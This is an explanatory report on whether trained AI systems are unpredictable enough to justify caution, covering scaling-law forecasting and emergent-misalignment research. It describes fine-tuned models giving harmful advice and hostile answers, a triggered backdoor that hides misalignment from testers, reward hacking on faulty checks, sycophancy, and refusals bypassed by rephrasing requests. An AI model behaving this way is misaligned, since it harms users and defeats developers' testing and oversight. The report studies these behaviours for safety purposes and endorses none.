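# Unpredictability of trained AI systems as a reason for caution

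## The argument and the terms it uses

The argument from unpredictability is used in AI safety, the field that studies how AI systems could do damage and how people might prevent it. Companies produce AI models by training them, and developers themselves say they often fail to foresee what a trained model can do or how it will behave. Its proponents conclude that, because unforeseen behaviour may be dangerous, developers and governments should take more care over these systems than over machines they understand. Optimists reply that the surprises so far have mostly been harmless or useful. Much of the disagreement depends on what people mean by "unpredictable" and how much danger the argument's proponents have to establish.

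### How developers make a model

An ordinary program does something because a programmer wrote the instruction for it. *The Urgency of Interpretability*, by Dario Amodei, gives the example of a food delivery app, which lets customers tip the driver because somebody wrote the code for tipping. Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the companies that train the largest AI models, and he says nobody wrote comparable code for what such a model does. The model contains numbers rather than written instructions for each thing it does.

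More exactly, it is a neural network, made up of layers of small calculating units with connections between them. Each connection has a number (a "weight") that sets how strongly one unit affects another, and large models have billions or trillions of these weights. Training adjusts them automatically until the model's outputs score well on examples or tasks. In the first and largest stage, pre-training, a language model is given a stretch of text and predicts the next word. A procedure measures how wrong the prediction was, shifts the weights slightly so that a similar prediction would be better, and moves on to the next stretch. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence for governments, report that this stage uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

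Developers then fine-tune the trained model, which means training it further on a smaller, more specific set of examples, such as a collection of radiological images. They also "reward" the model for answers that people prefer, or for answers that a program can check, such as the solution to a maths problem. Reward here means only that the procedure shifts the weights to make such answers more frequent. Developers then test the model and repeat the process until they are satisfied with the results. They have to test because nobody can predict a model's behaviour just from knowing how it was trained.

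Developers choose the general design of the network, the data, the scoring rule and the procedure that adjusts the weights, and the behaviour results from training. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, likes to say that such systems are "grown more than they are built", and Amodei explains the comparison. A gardener picks the species, the water, the sunlight and the trellis, which roughly determine where the plant will grow but not its exact shape, and that shape is hard to explain even afterwards.

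The comparison describes the process well, but people sometimes conclude too much from it. Amodei's own list of things we understand in principle but not in detail includes economies, the human brain and snowflakes, and snowflakes are harmless. An argument that a system could be dangerous because it was grown also has to explain how the growth could go wrong, and there are two ways it can.

One gap is between what training scores and what the developer intends. Developers want a product that gives accurate and helpful information, while pre-training scores the model on predicting the next word, and Bengio and colleagues point out that these aims only partly coincide. The other gap is between the training examples and all other inputs. Generalisation is how a model behaves on inputs that differ from those it was trained on, and it is most of what matters about a model because users can type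 anything. For instance, developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users have got round the refusals by asking in a language that was rare in the training data or by putting the request in the past tense. Developers presumably did not mean to permit these requests, but the refusals did not generalise to them.

Misalignment is the general term for a model pursuing or doing something that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. A misaligned model can still score very well. Suppose developers reward a model whenever the software it writes passes a set of checks. As long as the checks are sound, trying to write software that works earns the same reward as trying to write software that passes the checks, so developers cannot tell from the reward alone which goal the model has learned. The difference appears only when someone gives the model a task with a faulty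 check.

### What counts as unpredictable

In this report, a surprise is an outcome that informed people had thought unlikely or had not considered. The definition refers to informed people because engineers may have expected a result that surprises the public.

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a paper that tries to formalize the subject, distinguishes a system's output from its "validity", meaning whether the output turns out correct, safe or otherwise good. The argument for caution concerns only whether people can predict validity. Nobody can predict the exact wording of a model's next answer, and nobody needs to, since original output is part of what customers pay for. A company that orders a marketing speech from a model hopes for something fresh, but it would still like to know in advance that the speech will contain nothing offensive.

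The same paper offers a definition of unpredictability, which in simplified form reads:

*Q = the minimum, over all forecasters p̂ in a family F, of the average of S(p̂, v)*

Here *v* is what happens (a safe outcome or an unsafe one, for example), *p̂* is a method that assigns probabilities to the possible outcomes beforehand, and *S* is a penalty that is lowest, on average, when those probabilities match the real frequencies. *F* is the set of methods that a given amount of data, computing power and time allows. Unpredictability is the penalty that the best method in *F* still incurs. It depends on who is predicting and with what means, so a better method can lower it without any change in the AI system. It is also different from badness, since a system that always fails has an unpredictability of zero.

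With that in hand, three situations that people tend to lump together come apart.

Sometimes no prediction was possible, and the extreme case is pure chance. If a weighted coin lands heads 70% of the time, the best forecaster says 0.7 before every throw and still has an average squared error of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, which no amount of study can reduce. With AI models, more often a pattern exists but nobody yet has a method for finding it, or nobody thought to ask. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) argued in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that whole areas of a model's competence can stay unknown until some input happens to bring them out. Their example was AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game whose makers had fine-tuned GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI. Players found that with the right inputs they could get it to discuss any topic, so the full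 range of GPT-3 was still accessible through the game.

In other cases people did predict, and were wrong. Bengio and colleagues describe a study of language models that researchers had fine-tuned to sound warm and empathetic. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their scores on standard tests stayed close to those of the more reliable versions. Anyone who forecast their reliability from the test scores would have missed the change. Failures of this sort embarrass the alarmed as well as the relaxed. Some theorists had assumed that a capable AI would pursue a single narrow goal with complete consistency, and Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, reports that his company's researchers found something much messier, with a wide range of humanlike motivations left over from the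 training text. (The theorists could answer that they had more powerful systems in mind.)

Developers can predict a model's average performance correctly and still be surprised by a particular ability. They use formulas called scaling laws to predict a model's average prediction error from its size, data and computing power. These formulas work well, but they don't predict which abilities will come with the lower error. Ganguli and colleagues compare this with the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to forecast than any given day, and give the example of adding three-digit numbers. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion weights answered correctly less than 1% of the time, a version with 13 billion reached 8%, and the version with 175 billion reached 80%.

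A system with good average performance is more useful if people can predict when it will fail. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* illustrates this with six imaginary self-driving cars, all with an average performance of 62.5%. For one car, a passenger who knows how winding the road is can predict fairly well whether the trip will succeed, and can avoid the trips that won't. For another, the passenger can do the same by knowing how foggy it is. Two of the cars fail in no pattern that road or weather reveals. A sensible person could use only some of the six, even though their averages are the same.

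These situations call for different remedies. More research may find the missing method, and a record of wrong forecasts is a reason to widen the error margins on the next forecast. When only the average is known, the remedy is to examine individual cases. "AI is unpredictable" is therefore a poor premise unless the person using it specifies which situation they mean.

### The argument in four steps

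Written out, it goes like this:

1. Theory and expert judgement often fail to predict how trained systems will behave.
2. The range of behaviour that people have to take seriously is therefore wide, and it includes dangerous behaviour.
3. Some of the harm from such behaviour would be beyond anyone's power to undo.
4. So developers and governments have reason for more caution than they would need if they understood these systems well.

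Bengio and colleagues support step 1, writing that developers cannot always predict what behaviours will emerge when they train a new model. Mature safety-critical industries often require a system to meet a numerical standard of reliability, but computer scientists cannot yet give robust assurances of that kind for AI.

The argument depends mostly on step 2. A system's possible behaviour can vary widely without including anything harmful, as with a poetry generator whose poems are hard to predict. Greater capability makes the range more likely to include harmful behaviour. A system that can write working software can also help to write malware, and one that acts on a computer without supervision can do things that no one asked for. Step 2 is therefore much more plausible for a capable model with access to the outside world than for a weak one without it, and it becomes more plausible as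 models improve.

Step 3 holds for some harms but not others. When a company runs a model on its own machines and the model gives bad answers, the company can retrain it or switch it off. If the company has published the weights for anyone to download, it cannot recall them, and users can remove the safeguards more easily. In the most extreme scenarios, AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it.

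In the comparison in step 4, the well-understood system can be dangerous too, as explosives are. But people who understand a danger can take precautions where they are needed and leave other activities unrestricted. Without that understanding, they have to take broader precautions or move more slowly while they learn more.

"Caution" also covers many measures short of stopping. In 2025 several companies tested new models and could neither show nor rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. They released the models with additional safeguards. This roughly illustrates the argument, though such safeguards cost money and can get in the way of legitimate users. Bengio and colleagues call the general problem the "evidence dilemma": policymakers who act early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to the harm.

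### Who disputes which step

An optimist typically grants step 1 and objects to step 2. Developers train models to do what people ask, so on this view nothing would give a model a dangerous impulse, just as nothing would give one to a robot vacuum cleaner. The comparison comes from Amodei, who is summarising a position he rejects. The optimist adds that the surprises so far have been mostly benign.

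The confident pessimist objects earlier, at step 1, and thinks the conclusion is far too mild. On this view, power is useful for almost any goal, so training a model on a wide variety of demanding tasks will teach it to seek power, and we can predict this even if we can't predict the details. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky are the best-known holders of this view, and they start from the same picture of training as Olah. According to *Grown, Not Crafted*, a web guide from You On AI Field Guide, their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a chapter with that title.

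Someone who holds that nobody can know accepts step 1 so completely that they can no longer support step 2. If we have no idea what will happen, we have no grounds for singling out the dangerous possibilities, and therefore none for step 4. The economist Tyler Cowen has made a similar argument, and the blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, accused him of inferring "it'll be fine" from "nobody knows".

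### How much danger the argument needs

A person can accept all four steps and still think that a new model will almost certainly turn out fine. Amodei's position is close to this. He denies that misalignment is inevitable, or even probable from first principles, but still treats it as a real risk. To show that disaster is likely, one would also have to identify a mechanism that would cause it and give reasons to expect that mechanism to operate.

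The argument needs more than a bare possibility, though, because nobody can strictly rule out that even a pocket calculator will cause a catastrophe. A precaution that costs $1 and halves the chance of a $1,000 loss is worth taking if that chance was 2%, since it saves $10 on average. If the chance was one in a million, the precaution saves $0.0005 on average and isn't worth taking. "Nobody can rule it out" therefore has to mean that nobody can show the probability is below the level at which precautions become worth taking. That level depends on the size of the loss and the cost of the precautions.

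This is a problem for the argument's defenders, because step 1 is that theory and expert judgement are poor guides to what trained systems will do. Someone still has to judge whether the chance of serious harm is closer to 2% or to one in a million.

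## How well developers can predict what a model will be able to do

Step 1 of the argument, that theory and expert judgement often fail to predict trained systems, is easiest to test on capabilities. Anyone can give a model a maths problem and mark the answer, whereas whether it will misbehave is a harder question with its own evidence. Developers have put a lot of work into forecasting capabilities because large training runs are expensive. They can forecast one number very well, but they have trouble using it to predict anything a user would care about.

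### What a scaling law predicts

The number is the model's average error in predicting text, which researchers call its "loss". In its simplest form a scaling law reads:

*L = E + k / Cᵇ*

*L* is the loss and *C* is the computing power used in training. *E* is the error that would remain no matter how much computing power a developer used, since nobody can guess every next word. Researchers find *k* and *b* by training small models and fitting the curve to the results. If *b* is 0.1, each tenfold increase in computing power shrinks the removable part of the error, *L − E*, to about 79% of what it was.

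*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most widely used version of the scaling law, which has one term for the number of weights and another for the amount of training data. The computing power needed for training is proportional to the product of these two quantities, so a developer with a fixed computing budget can work out the best split between a bigger model and more data.

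Ganguli and colleagues describe only tiny deviations from these curves over several orders of magnitude, and they think this has changed how companies build models. Developers who once worked by trial and error can now calculate how much it will cost to reach a given loss and decide whether it's worth the money.

Researchers have sometimes got scaling laws wrong. Kaplan and colleagues concluded in 2020 that the number of weights should grow much faster than the amount of data, so developers trained their early language models on too little text. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that the two should grow at the same rate. Lourie and colleagues think the poor record of scaling laws in small models comes mostly from careless tuning. Before training, a developer has to pick settings such as how much each step changes the weights, and small models are very sensitive to the choice. More effort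 at tuning removed this kind of unpredictability. When the researchers tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they couldn't see a law at all. With 64 it was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate.

People use models for their abilities, and a specific ability can come as a surprise even when the loss is predictable. Ganguli and colleagues explain that any one task is a tiny part of everything a model can output, so performance on it can change quickly while the average changes smoothly. Besides three-digit addition, they cite Gopher, a DeepMind model. Versions with fewer than 6 billion weights scored under 30% on a multiple-choice test of language understanding where guessing earns 25%, and the version with 280 billion scored 60%. A series of Google models that write programs improved very little over a hundredfold increase in size. Then a doubling from 68 to 138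 billion weights raised the share of programs that worked from 6% to 13%.

### Sudden abilities and how people score them

In 2022, Wei and colleagues called an ability "emergent" if models perform at random up to a certain scale and well above random after it, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts. One of their examples was modular arithmetic, which works with remainders, like the hours on a clock. Smaller models seemed incapable of it, and according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), accuracy suddenly began to rise once training took more than about 10²² arithmetic operations. If abilities can appear this suddenly, a test that finds no sign of an ability in a small model gives little assurance that a larger one will lack it.

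Schaeffer and colleagues objected in 2023 that the suddenness might come from the scoring. Imagine a task with ten steps, all of which have to be right, and suppose that a mistake in one step makes a mistake in the next neither more nor less likely. The chance of completing the task is then the accuracy on a single step, multiplied by itself ten times:

| Accuracy on each step | Chance of getting all ten right |
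|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 3% |
| 0.8 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 60% |

When a problem takes many steps and every step must be right, accuracy per step improves steadily, while success on the whole problem stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. On a test of 200 such problems, a model that gets half its steps right would most likely score zero. A developer who looked only at the score couldn't tell it from a model that gets every step wrong.

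A jump in the score therefore doesn't prove that there was a jump inside the model. Developers can instead measure single steps, or award partial credit, and extrapolate from those results. But many tasks really are all-or-nothing. Someone who needs a working program can't use nine correct steps and one fatal error, so the right-hand column is the one that matters to them.

Getting from one column to the other is also harder than it looks, because the multiplication magnifies mistakes. A developer who forecasts 0.90 per step and gets 0.95 is wrong by 5 percentage points on the step and by 25 on the task. (Real tasks don't come with a known number of steps either, and a model can sometimes repair an earlier mistake, which the table ignores.)

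Scoring doesn't explain every reported jump. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, attributes some of the jumps to the choice of measure, but it also cites several studies in which researchers saw sharp transitions in smooth measures, including the loss on individual examples within a single training run. The explanation from Schaeffer and colleagues is good but leaves part of the phenomenon unexplained.

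### Forecasting a test score before training the model

A developer can try to predict a large model's test score by training a series of small models, fitting a curve to their scores and extending it. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study to see how often a usable curve exists. On 18 of them, or 39%, scores improved smoothly as the loss fell. On the other 28, scores were too noisy to read, showed no trend, went up and down, jumped suddenly, or worsened as the loss fell. They also looked at ten tasks that two separate groups had used. On a test of common-sense questions, one group's models followed a clean trend and the other's did not, even though the set-ups differed only in details such as the number of answer choices.

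The 39% figure is easy to overinterpret. Lourie and colleagues counted a task as predictable only if its scores lay close to a straight line after a simple transformation, so they grouped regular S-shaped curves with irregular ones. They also classified trends in existing data rather than making forecasts and checking their accuracy.

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), at Apple, did make forecasts, with much better results. For *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, they ran 130 controlled training experiments. They fitted curves to the runs that used less computing power, then predicted scores on 12 standard tests ("benchmarks") for runs that used up to 6.7 times as much. Their predictions were off by about 2 percentage points on average. The largest error was 5.6 points, on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

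A company can build a consistent series like this from its own models, but outsiders who collect other people's models usually can't, so the public record may understate how well developers can predict abilities. However, the Apple team made the task easier by fitting its curves only to runs that scored at least 5 points above random guessing, because lower scores were too erratic. Its method therefore works only once an ability has begun to show, while people who worry about emergence are concerned with abilities that haven't appeared yet.

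*Hinted Scaling Laws*, by van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), deals with that case. The researchers help small models by showing them the opening of a worked solution, showing them the whole solution with some words blanked out, or letting a stronger model influence their choice of each word. With enough help, a model that scores nothing unaided will solve some problems. Accuracy rises smoothly with the amount of help, much as it does with model size, so the researchers can fit a single formula to both and then set the help to zero to estimate accuracy without help.

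The hardest test was to predict how the largest model in a family called Delphi would score on GSM8K, using only models with at most a thousandth of its computing power. The largest model scored 25.9%. The forecast with hints was within 3 points of that, while an ordinary curve was 13 points too low. In another family, Qwen2.5, an ordinary curve through the two smallest models gave almost 100% on competition maths for a model that scored 12%, while the forecast with hints missed by 3 points. Across all the families and tests, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

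This is strong evidence that a better method could have predicted some "unpredictable" abilities. But the method needs a correct worked solution to each problem, which is easy to supply for school maths and much harder for tasks that no one has yet done. The forecasts were also sensitive to chance differences between training runs. On Delphi, the best method's average error was 3.3 points when the researchers combined several runs at most model sizes and 10.2 when they used one. All the target models also already existed. The researchers say safety teams could use the method to anticipate dangerous capabilities, but they haven't tried it on safety tests.

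Loss is predictable, but it is a decent guide to abilities only within one company's series of models and a poor one across models with different training histories. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues rely on the finding that models with the same loss have the same abilities, even abilities that no one could have named in advance, provided that the training data stay the same. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) ranked 18 reasoning models from six families on six difficult tests. A ranking by loss on general web text had a correlation of only 0.36 with the true order (1 would be perfect agreement). Measures of how well each model predicts the words of an expert's solution raised the correlation to 0.81.

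Models with different histories have often been trained differently after pre-training, and forecasts are worse for that later training. For *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 682 real training runs and asked forecasters to predict the rest of each run from its first 20%. They scored forecasts on a scale where 0 meant repeating the last value shown and 1 meant a perfect prediction. The best forecaster, a language model, scored 0.66 on the smooth loss curves of pre-training and fine-tuning. On the noisy curves from the stage that rewards good answers, the best score was 0.43, and the best conventional curve-fitting method in the main comparison scored 0.13. No method reliably identified the runs that would fail.

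### Which way the errors run

Governments have to plan around what the whole field will produce, not just one company's next model, and they mostly depend on expert judgement to predict it. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, the public and "superforecasters" (people with very accurate records in earlier forecasting tournaments).

*What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, a report by the Forecasting Research Institute, includes forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro, a test made up of competitive programming problems. The median expert expected the best model to score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. By the time the institute published its results, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 33%. The test's problems change over time, and later sets may be harder, but the answer to the forecasting question can no longer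 fall below 33%. The panellists disagreed a good deal, so some of them were presumably much closer than the median.

In a September 2025 paper, the institute had found that experts and superforecasters also underestimated progress on three other benchmarks, MATH, MMLU and QuALITY. Companies probably work hardest on whatever the popular tests measure. If so, scores on those tests would rise faster than general ability, and forecasters who were thinking about general ability would guess too low.

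Another of the institute's questions used a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR estimates the longest software task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. The figure was 1.5 hours at the time of the survey. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute gives the median forecasts for the end of 2026 as 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. Nobody can score those forecasts until the year is over, but they are odd given the same groups' forecasts for eight-hour tasks. The median expert expects the figure to slightly more than double, to 3.4 hours, by the end of 2026, but doesn't expect a similar increase from 3.4 to 8 hours until 2030. Superforecasters expect eight hours by 2028 and the public by 2037. Perhaps the experts foresee a sharp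 slowdown, or perhaps they answered the two questions without comparing them.

Overestimates of progress are also easy to find. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines*, a post on the forum LessWrong, shows that the *AI 2027* researchers, known for their scenario of very fast progress, moved their dates for artificial general intelligence later during 2025. Two of them, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, moved theirs earlier again in 2026. A change of date isn't the same as a failed forecast, but people who move a date later have usually seen less progress than they expected.

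On some tasks, models got worse as they got larger. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest that offered prizes for finding such tasks. It received 99 entries and gave prizes to 11. In one winning task, the model only had to repeat a sentence that contained a spelling mistake, but larger models more often corrected the mistake. The models tested were from 2023 or earlier, and some of the declines later reversed at greater scale. On a task that tested whether a model would ignore instructions planted in its input, performance first improved with size and then fell, so a forecaster who extended the early trend would have predicted improvement when performance was about to decline.

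For *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) gathered results from about 7,000 versions of models that anyone can download. They estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceed at each amount of pre-training, then checked whether the estimate held for later models. On four of six benchmarks, the share of later models above that score stayed within 2 percentage points of the expected 2%. On difficult maths problems, later models kept exceeding it. The comparison covers models with similar amounts of pre-training, so it shows how far better techniques can upset a forecast, but not what happens when models get much bigger.

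Forecasts can be too low or too high, so developers can't remove much of the unpredictability just by raising their estimates. Higher estimates would have helped with LiveCodeBench Pro, but not with the model that scored 12% when its developer's curve predicted almost 100%. When errors run both ways, a developer can only allow wider margins. If the ability is dangerous, the two kinds of error also have different consequences. A developer whose forecast is too high pays for safeguards before the model needs them, while one whose forecast is too low doesn't have the safeguards ready when the ability arrives.

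## How well researchers can predict harmful behaviour from training

Forecasting what a model will be able to do does not show how it will behave. Developers can use the loss to help forecast abilities, but they have no comparable number for forecasting whether a model will lie or give advice that would harm whoever follows it. Most of what researchers know about predicting such behaviour comes from studying one unexpected result, which a team found while working on another project and published in early 2025.

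### The surprise from insecure code

The team, which included Jan Betley and Owain Evans, had fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples of an assistant responding to requests for programming help with insecure code, without mentioning the security flaw. They wanted to know whether the model could report that it writes unsafe code. In a comment that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *On Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley says they also asked it whether it was aligned with human values. It gave itself a much lower score, so they checked whether it had become misaligned.

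Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of flawed examples can lead to broad misbehaviour, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes one such model. When asked questions unrelated to programming, it sometimes told users to electrocute themselves, recommended violence to people who wanted money fast, or argued for wiping out humanity, though it often answered normally.

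Small changes to the examples made the effect disappear. Fine-tuning on secure code didn't cause it, and fine-tuning on insecure code didn't either when the users in the examples said they needed the code for a computer security class. The flawed code therefore can't have been the whole cause. The team also fine-tuned a model to write insecure code only when a certain trigger appeared in the prompt. That model was misaligned only when the trigger was there, so a tester who didn't know about it would have found nothing wrong.

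Before publishing, the team surveyed researchers who hadn't heard about the results. The team mixed the real findings into a long list of other plausible ones and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the real results as highly surprising, especially the mention of Hitler and the hostility to humans. Evans told 80,000 Hours, which publishes long interviews about AI, that it was "a little survey" and that he knew of no theory that would have predicted the effect.

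After publication, many people said they had expected the result. Mowshowitz thinks most of them were misremembering their earlier beliefs. One critic, Colin Fraser, did predict beforehand that interfering with some of a model's preferences would disturb others in unpredictable ways, but the result still surprised him. The survey is better evidence than these recollections because the team asked its questions before anyone knew the answers.

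However, researchers usually run a survey like this because they have already found something strange. It can show that experts failed to foresee one striking result, but not how often they fail. To estimate that, we need a sample of results that nobody picked for being surprising.

Wen, Si and colleagues used a broader sample in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025). They took pairs of competing research ideas from published papers and asked which idea had scored better on standard tests. On ideas about language processing, experts in the field picked the right one 48.9% of the time, no better than chance. A language model that the researchers had fine-tuned on earlier results and combined with a tool for finding related papers was right 64.4% of the time. The questions were about which method works better, not which makes a model dangerous, and the pairs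 were probably hard to separate because researchers mostly publish ideas that looked promising. Still, the result gives little reason to think that the experts in the small survey were unusually bad at predicting.

### Why the misbehaviour spreads

The original effect was weak in models that anyone can download. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) made it much stronger by training on bad advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports instead of code. In one example, a parent asks about a savings account for a child's education and the assistant recommends cryptocurrencies instead. In the strongest earlier result with a downloadable model, 6% of answers were misaligned and about a third were incoherent. The new models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time and were almost always coherent. All nine models tested, which came from three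 families and had between 0.5 and 32 billion weights, became misaligned on every dataset, although Google's Gemma models did so much less than the others.

A model trained on examples of bad medical advice could learn to give bad advice about medicine or to be harmful in general. Most people would expect it to learn the narrow lesson, since that describes the examples more exactly. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) investigates why models learn the general one.

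The researchers first tried to train a model to learn only the narrow lesson. Adding good advice on other subjects to the examples didn't work, but adding a penalty during training for any change in how the model answered questions outside medicine did. A model can therefore learn a narrow solution, but ordinary fine-tuning doesn't produce it. When the researchers removed the penalty and continued training, the models became generally misaligned again.

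The team then compared the two kinds of model. The general solution was more efficient, fitting the training examples better with a smaller change to the weights. It was also more stable, because random disturbances to the learned change worsened the fit less. Finally, it had more influence on the model's predictions of ordinary text, so pre-training had apparently already given the model a broad notion of bad behaviour that was easy to strengthen.

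One possible reason is that a narrowly harmful model has to decide each time whether a question is about medicine. If it wrongly decides that one isn't, it gives good advice where the training examples contain bad advice, and the scoring rule penalises a confident mistake like that very heavily. A generally harmful model never has to make the decision. (Models are very good at recognising medical questions, though, so this is unlikely to be the full explanation.)

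Soligo and colleagues' account is plausible, but they worked it out after they knew the result. In slides for a talk about the paper, they admit that their measures lack a strong theoretical basis and that they haven't tested whether the measures can predict anything. A useful theory would let a developer take a new dataset, calculate which solution is more efficient and stable, and predict how the model will generalise.

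It isn't clear whether the surprise was bad news. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a pessimist about AI who hadn't foreseen it, called it "possibly" the best AI news of 2025 up to then. If training a model to write insecure code makes it behave worse in general, then its good behaviours are apparently linked, and Yudkowsky thought this might keep AI systems well behaved for longer. He didn't expect it to change the eventual outcome.

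### Forecasting failures from the training data

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, built a benchmark of more than 5,000 prediction questions. Each asks whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will make a given type of failure more common. The questions cover 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 types of failure, including deception, power-seeking and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

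Ten of the datasets each consist of 1,000 examples of one failure in one field, such as business advice that praises bad ideas. The researchers kept only examples that an automatic safety monitor wouldn't flag, so that a quick look at the data wouldn't settle the question. Six datasets contain correct answers to factual questions. The other 16 come from two real collections of training data, and in ten of these the researchers replaced 10% to 50% of the examples with flawed ones.

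To find the right answers, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the models and gave them 200 multiple-choice questions for each failure, with one bad option per question. In one question, a user thinks putting all their savings into high-risk investments would be bold and smart, and the sycophantic option is to agree enthusiastically. They counted a failure as having emerged if the increase in bad choices after fine-tuning was statistically significant and larger than the shift they saw after fine-tuning on harmless data.

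The forecasters' main score was AUROC, the probability that a forecaster gives a higher estimate to a random case in which the failure emerged than to a random case in which it didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The final test had 426 cases, which combined the five strongest models with datasets that the forecasters hadn't trained on.

| Forecaster | AUROC |
|---|---|
| A model predicting its own behaviour | 0.448 |
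| Leading models, asked directly | 0.48 to 0.65 |
| A model fine-tuned on the forecasting task | 0.682 |
| How common each failure usually is, and nothing else | 0.713 |
| Leading models, also shown how weaker models turned out | 0.72 to 0.76 |
| Four signals combined by a formula | 0.801 |

The leading models predicted poorly when asked directly, even though they were given 100 examples from each dataset. A forecaster that used none of the data and relied only on which failures are common beat all of them.

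The best forecaster uses four signals, all of which are available before fine-tuning:

- *α* is how often the failure emerged in earlier fine-tuning runs.
- *γ* is how coherently the dataset pushes a model towards this particular failure. One language model reads 100 to 200 of the examples and writes a short report, and another turns the report into a score.
- *B* is the highest such score that the dataset gets for any failure on the list.
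- *b* is how often the model already chose the bad options.

A formula combines them into a probability *p*:

*p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z = −1.97 + 0.96α − 0.50γ + 2.40B − 0.19b*

Each signal is measured in standard deviations from its average. If all four are average, *z* is −1.97 and the forecast is 12%. If the dataset is one standard deviation worse than average on both *γ* and *B*, the forecast rises to 48%. *γ* has a minus sign because it almost always rises and falls with *B*, and the formula corrects one with the other. When Chen and colleagues removed *γ*, the forecasts were no worse.

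An AUROC of 0.801 is well above chance but leaves a lot of uncertainty. The failure emerged in about 22% of the test cases, and predicting 22% every time would give an average squared error of about 0.173. The four-signal forecaster's error was 0.134, a little under a quarter lower.

Some of that success comes from knowing which failures are common, which doesn't help a developer choose between two datasets. Reading the data does help, since the AUROC fell to 0.736 without the two signals that depend on it. But three of the four signals ignore which model is being trained, so for a given dataset and failure the forecast hardly changes from one model to another, even though the outcomes do. When Chen and colleagues divided up the variation in their training results, up to 40% of it came from particular combinations of model and dataset, which a forecast based mostly on the data can't predict.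 Some of that 40% was noise.

The benchmark's right answers also come from multiple-choice questions, and a model that picks a bad option from a list won't necessarily behave badly in conversation. This mattered when the researchers used their forecasts to remove risky examples from a real collection of chats. Models fine-tuned on the filtered data did better on the multiple-choice questions than models fine-tuned on the unfiltered data, though in some cases a simpler filter worked just as well. In a more realistic test, an automated auditor held long conversations with GPT-4.1, and the advantage over unfiltered data was too small to distinguish from chance.

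The benchmark had no human forecasters, so we can't say whether the experts who missed emergent misalignment in early 2025 would do better now. The five "strongest" models tested were weaker than the models making the forecasts. The setup imitates predicting a somewhat better model's behaviour from somewhat worse models reasonably well, but nobody has shown that the method works on the most capable systems.

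### Whether the effect was predictable all along

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers have made emergent misalignment sound more mysterious than it is. They describe it as ordinary generalisation, in which a model's behaviour changes most on prompts that resemble the training examples, and say that a developer can measure this resemblance before fine-tuning.

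When a model processes a prompt, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, and similar prompts tend to produce similar lists. Li and colleagues ran a flawed dataset through the original model and averaged the activations. They then measured how far the activations for each of 822 test prompts were from that average. After fine-tuning the model on the dataset, they had another model rate how evil the fine-tuned model's answers to the test prompts were, from 0 to 100.

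The fine-tuned models tended to give less evil answers to prompts that were further from the training data. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and evilness averaged −0.73, where −1 would mean the two rankings were exact opposites. The average was only −0.07 for the original models, so the fine-tuning must have produced the pattern.

This is a real regularity, though it is weaker than the number suggests. The researchers sorted the prompts by distance, put them in groups of up to 20 and used each group's average, which smooths out a lot of variation between individual prompts. They also reported the layer that gave the best correlation for each model, and they could only identify it after fine-tuning and scoring the model. (Many other layers showed the same pattern, so this choice probably didn't create it.)

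A more serious problem is that the method only predicts which prompts will produce misaligned behaviour if the model becomes misaligned. Every dataset has an average, including one made of good code, and some prompts will always be closer to it than others. A developer therefore can't use the distance to predict whether a dataset will cause misalignment at all, which is what the experts in the survey failed to foresee. Chen and colleagues' forecaster addresses that question, so the two methods would be more useful together.

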